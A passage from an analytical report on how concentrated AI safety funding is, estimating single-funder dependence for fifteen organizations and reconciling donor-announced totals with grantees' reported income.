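SFF's grant list helps because it names both the project and the charity that receives the money. In the 2025 round, one sponsor, Ashgro, was to receive seven awards and half of an eighth, worth up to $1.6 million in total, for projects as different as AI Safety Camp and a mathematical research group. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that also hosts projects, was to receive up to $1,091,000, but only $194,000 of that was for its own teams. The rest was for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Centre for AI Security and Access, so counting the whole sum as support for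 Rethink Priorities' own research would overstate that support more than fivefold.

Projects also move from receiving money through another organization to receiving it in their own name. Timaeus received its 2024 award through Ashgro and its 2025 award through its own corporation. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, first received money through Epistea, a Czech association, so its 2024 award would not appear in any US grantee's tax return. Such organizations' own returns begin partway through their history, and the missing years are often those in which they had the fewest donors.

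The first return after a move can also mislead. Redwood paid Constellation almost all of its funding in 2023, the year the two separated. Most of this money came from other funders, who had given it to Redwood for Constellation's work, so an analyst who wants to know who was supporting Constellation has to look at Redwood's donors.

### When separate donors own the same shares

An organization with many independent donors can still lose most of its income at once if the donors' wealth is in the same companies and those companies lose value. This risk matters more now that shareholders in AI companies plan to give more away.

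Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. At that valuation, the company's pledge alone would be worth about $75 billion. Other holders of Anthropic shares already fund AI safety, including Tallinn, who led the company's $124 million investment round in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is tied to OpenAI, whose value may well fall at the same time as Anthropic's.

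In September, before the listing, TNW wrote that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the valuations of the companies being scrutinized. It cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth each year would provide $37 billion annually, and Ransohoff said this could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave a larger fraction. A fall in valuations would reduce it. Most of this money won't go to AI safety, but even a small part would be large compared with the field's current funding.

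Suppose five Anthropic shareholders each provide 20% of an organization's income, and their giving rises and falls in line with the share price. The top-funder share is 20%. If the price halves, the organization loses half of its income, as much as if a funder with a 50% share had left. More generally, if s_i is donor i's share of income, e_i is the part of that donor's giving that follows the share price, and the price falls by a fraction d, the organization loses

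d × Σ s_i e_i

of its income. Real losses would probably be smaller and slower. Donors can sell shares and hold the proceeds in other investments, which is easier now that Anthropic trades publicly, and some will keep their promises even when their wealth falls. An analyst would need to know what each donor owns, and few donors publish that.

Common exposure of this kind is different from common control. A crash may make all five shareholders poorer, but none of them can end the others' grants. If one stops giving because they dislike the organization's latest report, the other 80% of its income is unaffected. Under common control, one person or body can stop several payments that look separate in the accounts.

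The $10 million organization from the start of this section may face both risks. Coefficient chose $6 million of its income and could stop recommending those grants. Suppose that SFF's $2 million came from Tallinn, that Longview's donors work at Anthropic, and that Tallinn's and these donors' giving follows Anthropic's share price. If the price halved, the organization would lose $2 million. Tallinn and Longview's donors are not a single funder, because they make their decisions separately, but the organization shouldn't assume that they could make up for each other's losses in a crash. TNW reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient's money comes mainly from a Facebook fortune, so it might be able to help.

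Some grantees limit their ties to AI companies by restricting who can donate. METR can't accept gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, so an employee can't avoid the rule by giving through a donor-advised fund. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, had earlier written that it was open to donations from individual employees if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. The current rule doesn't mention investors, and METR still thanks SFF for its recommendations, so its income remains partly exposed to Anthropic's share price through Tallinn.

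## How many AI safety organizations depend on a single funder?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI safety organizations that get more than a stated share of their income, such as half, from one funder. The available evidence consists of individual cases. Of the 15 organizations compared below, four clearly or very probably depend on one funder, and one probably doesn't. Public records aren't enough to tell whether the other ten do.

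In the spring of 2026, a contractor for the training program MATS tried to list every organization working on AI safety, with its headcount and annual spending. This is the closest thing to a census of the field. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) leaves the results to a formal report, which the contractor expected MATS to publish later that year. Spending figures for the whole field would be very useful as denominators, but they wouldn't show which funders the money came from.

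According to the notes, even the number of organizations is hard to establish. Many projects are little more than a website with a problem statement and a contact address, and others work on AI safety only part of the time. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers working on several global problems, devotes an estimated 10% to 25% of its money and effort to AI risk. Including or excluding such cases could greatly change the proportion of organizations that depend on a single funder.

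Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees have said they want more funders, and CFG, a European policy group, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that it began moving to "a more diversified funding base" that year. These are statements of intent, and a group that has begun to diversify may still get most of its money from one funder.

### Policy, training and evaluation groups

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is close to the threshold. Coefficient's grants from February 2025 total $3.44 million, or 29% of the $11.9 million GovAI spent that year. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* adds $2.8 million, bringing the total to $6.24 million, or 52% of spending.

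That 52% could be too low, because the June entry mentions a grant from May 2025 without its amount. But if the June grant was meant to last two years and only half of it belongs in 2025, the share falls to 41%. The 52% could also be too high because GovAI was doubling in size. Organizations that grow so fast often raise money well before they spend it, so its income may have been higher than its spending.

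Databases that compile such records need checking against each organization's own documents. Longterm Wiki's profile of GovAI lists 2024 revenue of $5.7 million but annual expenses of only $919,661, whereas GovAI's annual report implies that it spent about $6 million that year.

BlueDot Impact, a training organization, had raised $71 million by September 2026, according to its chief executive, whom Manifund cites. Coefficient's three-year grant of $25.6 million is 36% of that total, and Coefficient would need to have given another $9.9 million to account for half. Coefficient made at least one other grant, to support a career-transition program that it handed over to BlueDot in September 2026, but the amount isn't public.

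Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700, which followed earlier support in June 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among 11 recipients of grants totaling more than $5 million. Grants were only part of its income. Apollo generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a market price, and it refuses other grants and investments from those it evaluates, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo had a fiscal sponsor, so its total income didn't appear in a tax return of its own.

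In January 2026 Apollo began turning into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) announced a first investment round led by 50Y, with nine other investors. Philanthropy still funds some of the research and governance work. The top-funder share isn't a natural measure for the new company, because it doesn't file Form 990 and investors' money is capital rather than income. The company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside valuation. If that price was high, the new company could be the nonprofit's main source of revenue for the year.

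Lightcone Infrastructure runs the forum LessWrong and the event venue Lighthaven. It sought $2 million for its work in 2026, and the donation page for its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows $1,457,155 raised. SFF separately awarded it $1,311,000 in its 2025 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Lightcone Infrastructure* (2026). About $661,000 of this seems to be an ordinary grant, and the rest is probably a matching pledge. SFF's share of these known gifts is between 31% and 47%, depending on how much of the pledge Lightcone claimed.

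Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, commented on the contractor's notes that the nonprofit Ought had also recently given Lightcone perhaps $1 million. That would reduce the largest known share to about a third. One person could still have given most of Lightcone's known gifts, but only if they gave more than $1 million of the $1.46 million on the donation page.

For several other organizations, the known amounts are too small a part of the picture to support even a range:

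- MATS received $660,000 from Open Philanthropy for research in its winter 2024–25 cohort, which says little about who paid for the rest of the program.
- The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) doesn't name its funders. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation lists LawAI's EU team as a grantee, but a grant to one team could be a small part of the budget. LawAI had 28 staff at the end of 2025.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group founded by a former member of Congress, has 34 employees and probably spends more than $20 million a year, according to the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. Coefficient is one of several large funders, and would have to give more than $10 million a year to provide half.

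### Fifteen organizations compared

The table combines these cases with the organizations whose accounts are examined in earlier sections. "Coefficient" includes grants it made as Open Philanthropy. Where the income column shows spending or gifts instead, the share is a percentage of that amount.

| Organization | Period | Income | Largest known funder | Share | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
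| Redwood Research (technical) | 2021–24 | $36.0M | Coefficient | 79% | Tax returns, grant lists | High |
| Resolution (technical) | 2026 | Grant of up to $160M | Coefficient | 100% | Resolution | High, for its first year |
| Epoch AI (data and research) | 2025 to Oct. 2026 | $36.7M in listed gifts | Coefficient | 94% | Epoch AI | Medium; omits fees and small gifts |
| FAR.AI (technical) | 2025 | Over $30M in commitments | Coefficient | Very probably over 50% | FAR.AI, grant records | Medium |
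| Center for AI Safety (technical) | 2022–23 | $22.7M | Coefficient | 47–55% | Grant records | Medium |
| MIRI (technical) | 2020–24 | $38.5M | Anonymous donor or Coefficient | 20–53% | Tax returns, MIRI | Medium |
| Apollo Research (technical) | 2023–25 | | Coefficient | | Open Philanthropy | |
| GovAI (policy) | 2025 | $11.9M spent | Coefficient | 41–52%, plus the May grant | Good Ventures, Longterm Wiki | Medium |
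| Center for AI Safety Action Fund (policy) | 2023 | $0.7M | Jaan Tallinn | 58%, if recorded that year | Cause IQ, SFF | Low |
| LawAI (policy) | 2025 | $5.1M spent | | | LawAI | |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (policy) | 2026 | Probably over $20M spent | | | *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* | |
| BlueDot Impact (training) | 2022 to Sept. 2026 | $71M raised | Coefficient | At least 36% | Manifund | Medium |
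| MATS (training) | 2024–25 | | Coefficient | | Open Philanthropy | |
| Lightcone Infrastructure (community) | 2025–26 | $2.1M–$2.8M in known gifts | SFF | 31–47% | Lightcone Infrastructure, Longterm Wiki | Low |
| Percy Liang's group at Stanford (university) | | | Coefficient | | Coefficient | |

Redwood, Resolution, Epoch and FAR.AI each depend on a single funder. Epoch's fees and investment income are unknown, but they would have to exceed $32 million in less than two years to bring Coefficient's share down to half. Lightcone is probably not dependent. If each of the other ten could fall on either side of the threshold, between four and 14 organizations in the table are dependent.

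### What the comparison supports

Dependence is much easier to prove than independence, so finding four dependent organizations and one independent one does not mean that dependent organizations outnumber independent ones four to one. To prove dependence, an analyst needs only one large grant and a figure for total income. To prove independence, the analyst has to show that no donor gave more than half of that income, including anonymous donors and people who gave through several charities. That takes a nearly complete list of donors, which few organizations publish.

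Coefficient adds to this bias by publishing its grants and their amounts, which makes the organizations that depend on it the easiest to identify. A group that got 90% of its money from a private individual would probably have a blank in the table.

All four organizations that clearly depend on a single funder do technical research or collect data on AI. None of the policy groups clearly does, but this isn't evidence that they have more funders. GovAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund may both be above the threshold, and the other two don't publish enough to tell. It is equally unclear whether the training groups depend on a single funder. The Stanford group can't be classified because its budget is missing, and one group couldn't represent university groups anyway.

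The comparison is weakest for small organizations. Redwood's revenue averaged $9 million a year, and the other three dependent organizations had more. Only the Action Fund is known to have had an income below $1 million. Small groups could easily outnumber large ones, and would then determine the share of organizations that depend on one funder.

New groups may tend to start out dependent on one funder. BlueDot's Seed Grants provide $20,000 to $200,000 over six to 12 months to start a project or organization, according to Manifund. A founder with one of these grants and no other income has a top-funder share of 100%. But Timaeus started with money from four people, and many new groups may add a second funder within a year or two.

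A count that checked only for dependence on Coefficient would miss organizations that depend on other funders. Tallinn may have provided most of the Action Fund's income in 2023, and an anonymous cryptocurrency investor may have done the same for MIRI. The Future of Life Institute's largest grant in 2025 was $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which depended on the institute if its income was less than $4.6 million.

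The 15 organizations are also not a random sample. Most are well known, and they are included partly because someone published figures about them. A margin of error for the whole field would therefore be meaningless.

Donor totals can add one thing to these cases, a minimum in dollars. Let D be Coefficient's share of all the field's income, and let x be the fraction of that income that goes to organizations with more than half of their money from Coefficient. Those organizations get at most all of their income from Coefficient, and the others at most half. So

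D ≤ x + (1 − x)/2, which means x ≥ 2D − 1

If Coefficient's share of the field's income (D) was 72% in 2025, as Manifund's figures suggest, at least 44% of that income went to organizations that depended on Coefficient. With the 54% share forecast for 2026, the minimum is only 8%. Both shares, and therefore both minimums, are probably too high, because Manifund's total leaves out fees, government contracts and many donors. If Coefficient's true share is half or less, the minimum is zero. Even an accurate minimum wouldn't be enough to work out how many organizations depend on Coefficient.

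### Did dependence rise or fall?

Three organizations in the table have usable figures for two periods, and they didn't all move in the same direction.

Coefficient's share of Redwood's revenue rose from 78% in 2021–22 to 83% in 2023–24. At Epoch, its share of listed gifts fell from 98% in 2023–24 to 94% between January 2025 and October 2026. The fall is smaller when gifts are grouped by source of wealth, because adding the Moskovitz money that Epoch received through SFF to Coefficient's grants raises the later share to 96%.

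The Center for AI Safety changed more. It got about half of its revenue from Coefficient in 2022 and 2023, but had no known majority funder in 2024. It may have replaced one dominant funder with several, or with another that hasn't been identified.

A merger can also change how much an organization depends on one funder. Timaeus had early backers and later received two grants totaling $1,557,000 from Open Philanthropy. It is now part of Resolution, so it shares Resolution's dependence on Coefficient.

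These cases are too few to show a trend, and 2026 may look quite different. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start AI safety organizations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. An organization that starts this way may have no other funder at first.

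Other sources are growing too. Lightcone Commons, a new process in which several donors fund projects on the advice of part-time evaluators, was expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to the new GTR AI Safety Fund, which backs individuals and early-stage organizations. Whether reliance on single funders rises will depend partly on whether these funders support Coefficient's grantees or other groups. If they fund other groups, the field could have more large donors while many organizations still rely on just one.

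### Trace, a database of grants

A proper count would need records for hundreds of organizations. The best starting point is Trace, a public database that Manifund released in August 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Its makers wanted it to be more comprehensive than existing lists such as Longterm Wiki and OpenBook. Anyone can download the data on all the grants or submit a correction.

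Manifund lists 23 active sources for Trace, each with the date of its last update. They include the grant lists of Coefficient, SFF and Longview, Form 990 filings, and disclosures by recipients. Some entries are less certain. Those from the older Donations List Website are preliminary, and those for the FTX Future Fund come from an archived site. The fund may not have paid some of its grants in full, because it collapsed with the FTX cryptocurrency exchange in 2022.

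Trace has an average of about two and a half grants per recipient, and many recipients probably have only one. Dividing the amount from each recipient's largest funder by the recipient's recorded total would give every recipient with a single recorded grant a top-funder share of 100%. The field would then look extremely dependent on single funders, even though many of these recipients may have had other income that nobody recorded.

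When a fund doesn't publish its giving, Trace includes a rough total marked as an estimate. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, pools money from several donors. Manifund reports a total of $47 million for it, but Trace itemizes only 9% of that. The other $43 million or so counts toward the field's funding but can't be assigned to particular grantees, so a group with grants from both this fund and Coefficient may appear in Trace with Coefficient's money alone.

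Large grants can also be missing. As of November 1, 2026, Coefficient's public database, one of Trace's sources, didn't include Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution or its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood. Unless Trace gets them from another source, it will understate how much both organizations depend on Coefficient.

### From grant records to top-funder shares

Before calculating top-funder shares from Trace, an analyst has to merge different names for the same organization. For example, Longterm Wiki's checkers found that SFF's grant to Lightcone Infrastructure was filed under Lighthaven, Lightcone's event venue. Without a merge, Lightcone's income would be split between two entries. But merging every name that contains "Lightcone" would also be wrong, because Lightcone Commons advises on other people's money.

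Funders' names need the same care, because Coefficient and the Swiss grantmaker Macroscopic (formerly Polaris Ventures) have changed theirs. If a group got 30% of its income under each of a funder's two names, counting the names separately would make its top-funder share 30% instead of 60%.

The analyst must then remove duplicates. For example, Jaan Tallinn's $600,000 gift to Epoch AI in January 2025 could enter a database twice, once from Tallinn's list of donations and once from Epoch's. Pass-through grants are harder to handle. If Coefficient pays BlueDot and BlueDot then pays a new project, the analyst should record each payment as income for its recipient, but should not also credit the project with Coefficient's original grant.

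Some intermediaries' accounts need to be split up. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient administer grants and manages expenses for 26 research groups, according to the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. It also works on risks other than AI. Money it handles for a research group should count as that group's income, even if it appears in the initiative's accounts.

A funder's share of an organization's whole income has to include every grant it made to that organization, whatever subject label Trace gives the grant. Leaving out a biosecurity grant but keeping the organization's full income in the denominator would make the share too small. An AI program also assigned most of the labels, and some may be wrong.

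A multi-year grant has to be spread over its term in both the numerator (the funder's contribution) and the denominator (the organization's total income). Suppose BlueDot recorded its whole three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient in 2025 and had $10 million a year (an invented figure) from other sources. Its recorded income for 2025 would be $35.6 million, and Coefficient's share would be 72% before spreading the grant. Dividing one year's portion of the grant, $8.5 million, by $35.6 million gives 24%, which is much too low because the denominator still includes all three years of the grant. The correct share is $8.5 million out of $18.5 million, or 46%.

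Finally, the analyst should divide by the income in the organization's tax return or accounts, adjusted for spreading, rather than by the grants in Trace. The difference can be large. Consider a training group with an income of $2 million:

| Source | Amount | In the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation X | $800,000 | Yes |
| Fund Y | $200,000 | Yes |
| 400 small donors | $600,000 | No |
| Course fees | $400,000 | No |
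| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 recorded |

Foundation X supplies 80% of the recorded grants but only 40% of the income. The missing small donors and fees have doubled its apparent share and moved the group across the threshold. In general, if q is a funder's share of recorded grants and c is the fraction of income that the records cover, its known share of income is

s = q × c

With q at 80% and c at 50%, this is the correct 40%.

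An analyst who doesn't know where the unrecorded money came from can only give a range. Foundation X might have sent some of it through another charity, so its share could be as high as

q × c + (1 − c)

which is 90% here. The tax return can narrow this. If it shows $400,000 in course fees, only the other $600,000 could have come from Foundation X, and the upper limit falls to 70%. The public support percentage may then help to rule out a dominant private donor.

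These formulas also show how much harder it is to prove that an organization is independent, meaning that no funder gave more than half its income. The upper limit on the largest funder's share has to be 50% or less. That means the largest recorded funder can have given at most 44% of the recorded grants if the records cover 90% of income, and at most 17% if they cover 60%. If the records cover less than half of income, they can't prove independence on their own, because a single unknown donor might have given everything that's missing.

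The analyst should keep a dated copy of the data, because grant records change after publication. Over two weeks in autumn 2026, one Coefficient fund's published total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million. SFF cut the total for its 2026 round by about $1.4 million within weeks of announcing it.

Income figures for 2026 will be available later than grant figures, since most returns for that year will appear in late 2027. Until then, funders' shares of 2026 income have to be calculated from budgets, spending estimates or the organizations' own figures.

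## Why do grantees' accounts and donor totals disagree?

Donors usually publish their totals long before grantees' accounts appear, so most estimates of funding concentration in AI safety start from those totals. These estimates disagree with grantees' accounts and with each other. Depending on the source, Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding ranges from 23% to 72%. The figures differ mostly because the estimates divide different sums of money by different totals. Arithmetic mistakes explain little of the range.

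### Estimates of Coefficient's share

Commentary from 2026 repeatedly puts Coefficient's share of tracked AI safety funding at 30% to 40%. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, "roughly 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding". The essay doesn't state the total, but those percentages imply $840 million to $1.12 billion. The $336 million covers grants through 2024, so it misses the two years in which Coefficient's giving grew most. The essay later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011. That is less than a tenth of the correct amount, since Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts Coefficient's grants since 2014 at over $4 billion.

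Longterm Wiki also uses the $336 million figure, but treats it as about 60% of "external funding", which implies a total of only $560 million. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, December 2024) puts Good Ventures' share at more than 50% of philanthropic funding, which excludes money from governments and industry.

A dataset published in July 2026 suggests how such different figures can coexist. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records $763.6 million in individual grants, including $176.8 million from Open Philanthropy and about $339 million from eight government bodies and programs. It also has Open Philanthropy's annual totals, which add up to $304.5 million, presumably because they include grants that the dataset doesn't list one by one. Open Philanthropy's share therefore depends on which of its two figures the analyst uses and on whether government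 money counts:

| Figure for Open Philanthropy | Share with government money | Share without it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual grants, $176.8M | 23% | 42% |
| Annual totals, $304.5M | 34% | 55% |

The second row contains both a figure between 30% and 40% and one above 50%. The essay and Todd may therefore differ only in whether they count government money, but we can't confirm this because the essay doesn't give a total. For a study of grantees, it is usually better to leave governments out. Much of their money funds their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and never becomes a nonprofit's income. Including it lowers Coefficient's share of the total without making any grantee less dependent on Coefficient.

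Coefficient Giving describes itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy but gives no percentage. It estimates that climate philanthropy in 2024 was $9 billion to $15 billion, about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. The $168 million that Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year would be 22% to 37% of that total. That share is hard to reconcile with Todd's figure unless Coefficient also made large AI grants outside those categories, for example in policy.

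The 72% for 2025, from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, is the most recent estimate for a completed year. Its numerator, $409.3 million, combines two of Coefficient's funds. The fund devoted to AI gave $324.3 million of that, and using this amount alone lowers the share to 67%. Using Coefficient's own figure for its technical, security and fieldbuilding commitments, $351 million, gives 69%. The share changes little because Coefficient makes up so much of the total that a smaller numerator also shrinks the denominator.

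### The Weiss-Blatt map

The largest of these totals comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who maps the organizations that warn about AI risk. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier version of this work, which traced more than $1 billion to donors including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, cited the research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

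Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 totals $2.879 billion, of which Coefficient accounts for $2.034 billion, or 71%. This share is close to the 72% from Manifund's figures but doesn't confirm it, because Manifund's figures cover one year of giving, while the map adds together past grants, transfers between organizations and projected commitments.

Much of the map's $2.034 billion may be money that hasn't been given yet. Coefficient's $336 million through 2024, its $409 million for 2025 and the $1 billion it expects to give in 2026 add up to about $1.75 billion. More than half of that is for a year that isn't over, and the sum is still almost $300 million below the map's figure. To reach that figure, the map must count later commitments, transfers, or a broader range of grants than the $336 million does.

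The 71% could serve as a rough guide to who controls past and expected money. It can't be a share of grantees' income, because it includes projected commitments, which nobody has received, and can count a transfer twice when the recipient passes it on.

Some political estimates are broader still. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. The Post says a network of donors around Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy calls the article deceptive. The $37.8 billion matches an estimate in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* of what Anthropic's co-founders would give if they donated 80% of their wealth, and their pledge names no recipients. The $5.9 billion is well above the $3.5 billion in grants that Manifund's database, Trace, contained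 in November 2026, even though Trace includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes, according to *Announcing Trace*.

These are the main estimates side by side:

| Source | Coefficient's giving | Total | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | $336M | Not stated; $840M–$1.12B implied | 2017–2024 | 30–40% |
| Longterm Wiki | $336M | "External funding"; $560M implied | Not stated | About 60% |
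| Todd | Not stated | Philanthropy only | Around 2024 | Over 50% |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | $177M | $764M, with governments | 2005 to mid-2026 | 23% |
| Manifund | $409M | $566M from eight funders | 2025 | 72% |
| Manifund, forecast | $1B | $1.85B from 13 funders | 2026 | 54% |
| Weiss-Blatt | $2.034B | $2.879B | Past and projected | 71% |

### Where the differences come from

One cause is that donor-side shares count dollars rather than organizations. In Manifund's figures for 2025, five funders have both a dollar total and a count of grants or funded projects. Coefficient gave 89% of the five funders' combined money but made only 45% of their grants (232 of 511). Its donor-side share overstates the typical grantee's reliance on it only if it covers more of big organizations' budgets than of small ones'. Grant counts don't show whether it does, because a $50,000 grant may be a tiny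 group's whole income.

Donor totals also include grants to recipients that no sample of AI safety organizations would cover. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, made 823 grants averaging about $43,000, many of them to individuals. Schmidt Sciences' $10 million for 2025 went to 27 research projects, mostly at universities. Open Philanthropy's total for technical safety jumped to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI, an AI company.

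Leaving such grants out reduces the dollar total, but it can raise or lower a funder's share. Suppose a fifth of all the money goes to individuals and universities, and the rest goes to organizations. If a funder provides 72% of all the money but only 40% of that fifth, its share of the money that goes to organizations is 80%, so the donor-side figure of 72% is too low. If it instead provides 90% of that fifth, its share among organizations is 67.5%, and the donor-side figure is too high.

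Grant lists also omit fees, investment income and small gifts, which inflates a large funder's share. For Coefficient's share to fall from 72% to 50%, Manifund's 2025 table would have to be missing about $252 million of income, or 31% of the total once that income is included. The donors known to be missing gave far less. The Future of Life Institute gave $7.1 million, and the Astralis Foundation gave a little over $30 million in its first 18 months. Adding both amounts in full lowers Coefficient's share to 68%. The other $215 million or so would have to come from fees, governments, and donors who publish nothing. That would be a lot for a field in which so many groups depend on grants, but no record rules it out.

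A donor may announce money that the grantee can't yet record, or that never arrives. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million when it started but paid out $18.7 million before FTX collapsed, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. Counting the pledge instead of the payments would overstate FTX's share of funding and understate every other donor's.

Manifund's forecast for 2026 has the same weakness. It includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. Across all its programs, the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements by late September but had paid out less than $200 million. Without the $250 million, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62% instead of 54%.

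Part of Coefficient's own $1 billion is also only planned. The two public lists showed $287 million for 2026 by November. Three large grants missing from those lists, to Resolution, Redwood Research and a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, add roughly $240 million. That leaves at least $470 million that outsiders can't yet match to a recipient.

Even when funders pay everything they promised, timing can make the two figures disagree. While a funder's multi-year grants are growing quickly, the total it announces each year exceeds the spending its money supports that year. If it later stops making new grants, its announced total falls to zero while grantees are still spending the old ones.

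An analyst can count money twice when it passes through an intermediary, which raises or lowers the original funder's measured share depending on who is credited the second time. Suppose donors give $100 million, $60 million of it from one funder, and $20 million of that funder's money goes through a regrantor. The funder's correct share is 60%. Counting the $20 million again as the regrantor's own giving lowers the share to 50%, while counting it again as the funder's raises it to 67%.

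The known overlap in Manifund's 2025 table is $1.75 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave this money through Manifund's platform, so it appears under both names. Counting it once raises Coefficient's share by only about a fifth of a percentage point, which supports Manifund's view that double counting doesn't change the overall picture.

A transfer can matter far more when the recipient holds on to the money. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. Counting the money when Buterin gave it would produce a very different total from counting it when the institute made grants, which came to $7.1 million in 2025. Adding the whole gift to Longterm Wiki's implied total would cut Coefficient's share from 60% to 27%.

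Definitions of AI safety also differ. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.2 million at $28.2 million to $30.6 million, depending on how it treats organizations with several causes. Published figures for Coefficient's giving in 2024 range from $28 million for technical safety alone to $168 million with security and fieldbuilding included. A wider definition raises a funder's share if the funder provided a larger share of the added funding than of the funding already counted, and lowers it if the funder provided a smaller one.

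### A reconciliation with invented figures

Analysts can make these corrections in order, starting with what donors announced and ending with what organizations would report. Suppose Foundation F announces $300 million for AI safety in one year, and all listed donors, including F, announce $420 million in total. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the last column shows F's share after each step.

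| Step | Foundation F | All money | F's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced by donors | 300 | 420 | 71% |
| Remove grants outside AI safety | −30 | −40 | 71% |
| Remove grants to individuals and universities | −40 | −65 | 73% |
| Remove conditional money not yet earned | −20 | −30 | 74% |
| Add older conditional grants earned this year | +5 | +10 | 73% |
| Remove F's grants to a regrantor | −20 | −20 | 71% |
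| Add fees, small gifts and government contracts | 0 | +90 | 53% |
| Reported by organizations | 195 | 365 | 53% |

The regrantor is listed as a separate donor, so its grants stay in the second column. Removing F's payments to the regrantor prevents the same money from being counted twice. The organizations that received the regrants would also name the regrantor, not F, as the payer.

More than a third of F's announced money is missing from the organizations' accounts, but this hardly affects F's share, because the first five corrections reduce F's money and the total by similar proportions. Almost all of the fall in F's share from 71% to 53% comes from adding the $90 million that no donor list included. An analyst with limited time should therefore look for unlisted income before removing small duplicates, at least in a field where the listed donors make similar kinds of grants.

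Spreading multi-year grants over the years they cover also changes F's share. Suppose F's $195 million includes $90 million in new three-year grants, and $15 million of its earlier grants is for this year's work. Counting only this year's part of each grant reduces F's contribution to $150 million. If the other donors give one year at a time, the total falls to $320 million and F's share to 47%, less than half, even though every donor has paid the same amount as before.

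None of these percentages determines how many organizations depend on F, because the number also varies with how F divides its money between large and small organizations.

### Coefficient Giving in 2025

The same method works only partly for a real funder. For Coefficient in 2025, the starting point is the $409.3 million on its two public lists. Earlier sections traced some large grants from that year to particular organizations, and subtracting these leaves the amount not yet traced.

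| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient's two public lists for 2025 | $409.3M |
| FAR.AI, two grants | −$35.3M |
| BlueDot Impact | −$25.6M |
| Epoch AI | −$8.6M |
| GovAI, two grants | −$6.2M |
| Remainder if Redwood's grant isn't on the lists | $333.6M |
| Redwood Research | −$36.6M |
| Remainder if Redwood's grant is on the lists | $297.0M |

Records of the Redwood grant conflict, so the analysis needs two versions of it. TNW reported an award of about $36.6 million in November 2025. Coefficient has described its support as more than $70 million over two years, and Manifund couldn't find a grant of that size in the public database. Twice $36.6 million is about $73 million, so TNW's figure may be half of the larger commitment. Or it may be a separate grant that the database does include.

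Between 73% and 82% of Coefficient's listed giving for 2025 remains unexplained. Coefficient names the recipients of its public grants, so an analyst could match many more of these grants to grantees' 2025 tax returns as those become available. Part of the remainder will never match an AI safety organization's accounts, because it went to individuals, universities, or work on other risks. The $85 million from Coefficient's fund for global catastrophic risks is the least certain part.

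The starting figure may be too low because Manifund doesn't know how much Coefficient gave in unpublished grants. Smaller funders' records have gaps too. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lacks about 123 of the fund's 823 grants. The missing grants total $4.9 million, or 14% of all the money the fund gave. The size of the gap varies by year, and for 2025 the database matches the fund's own payout figures to the dollar.

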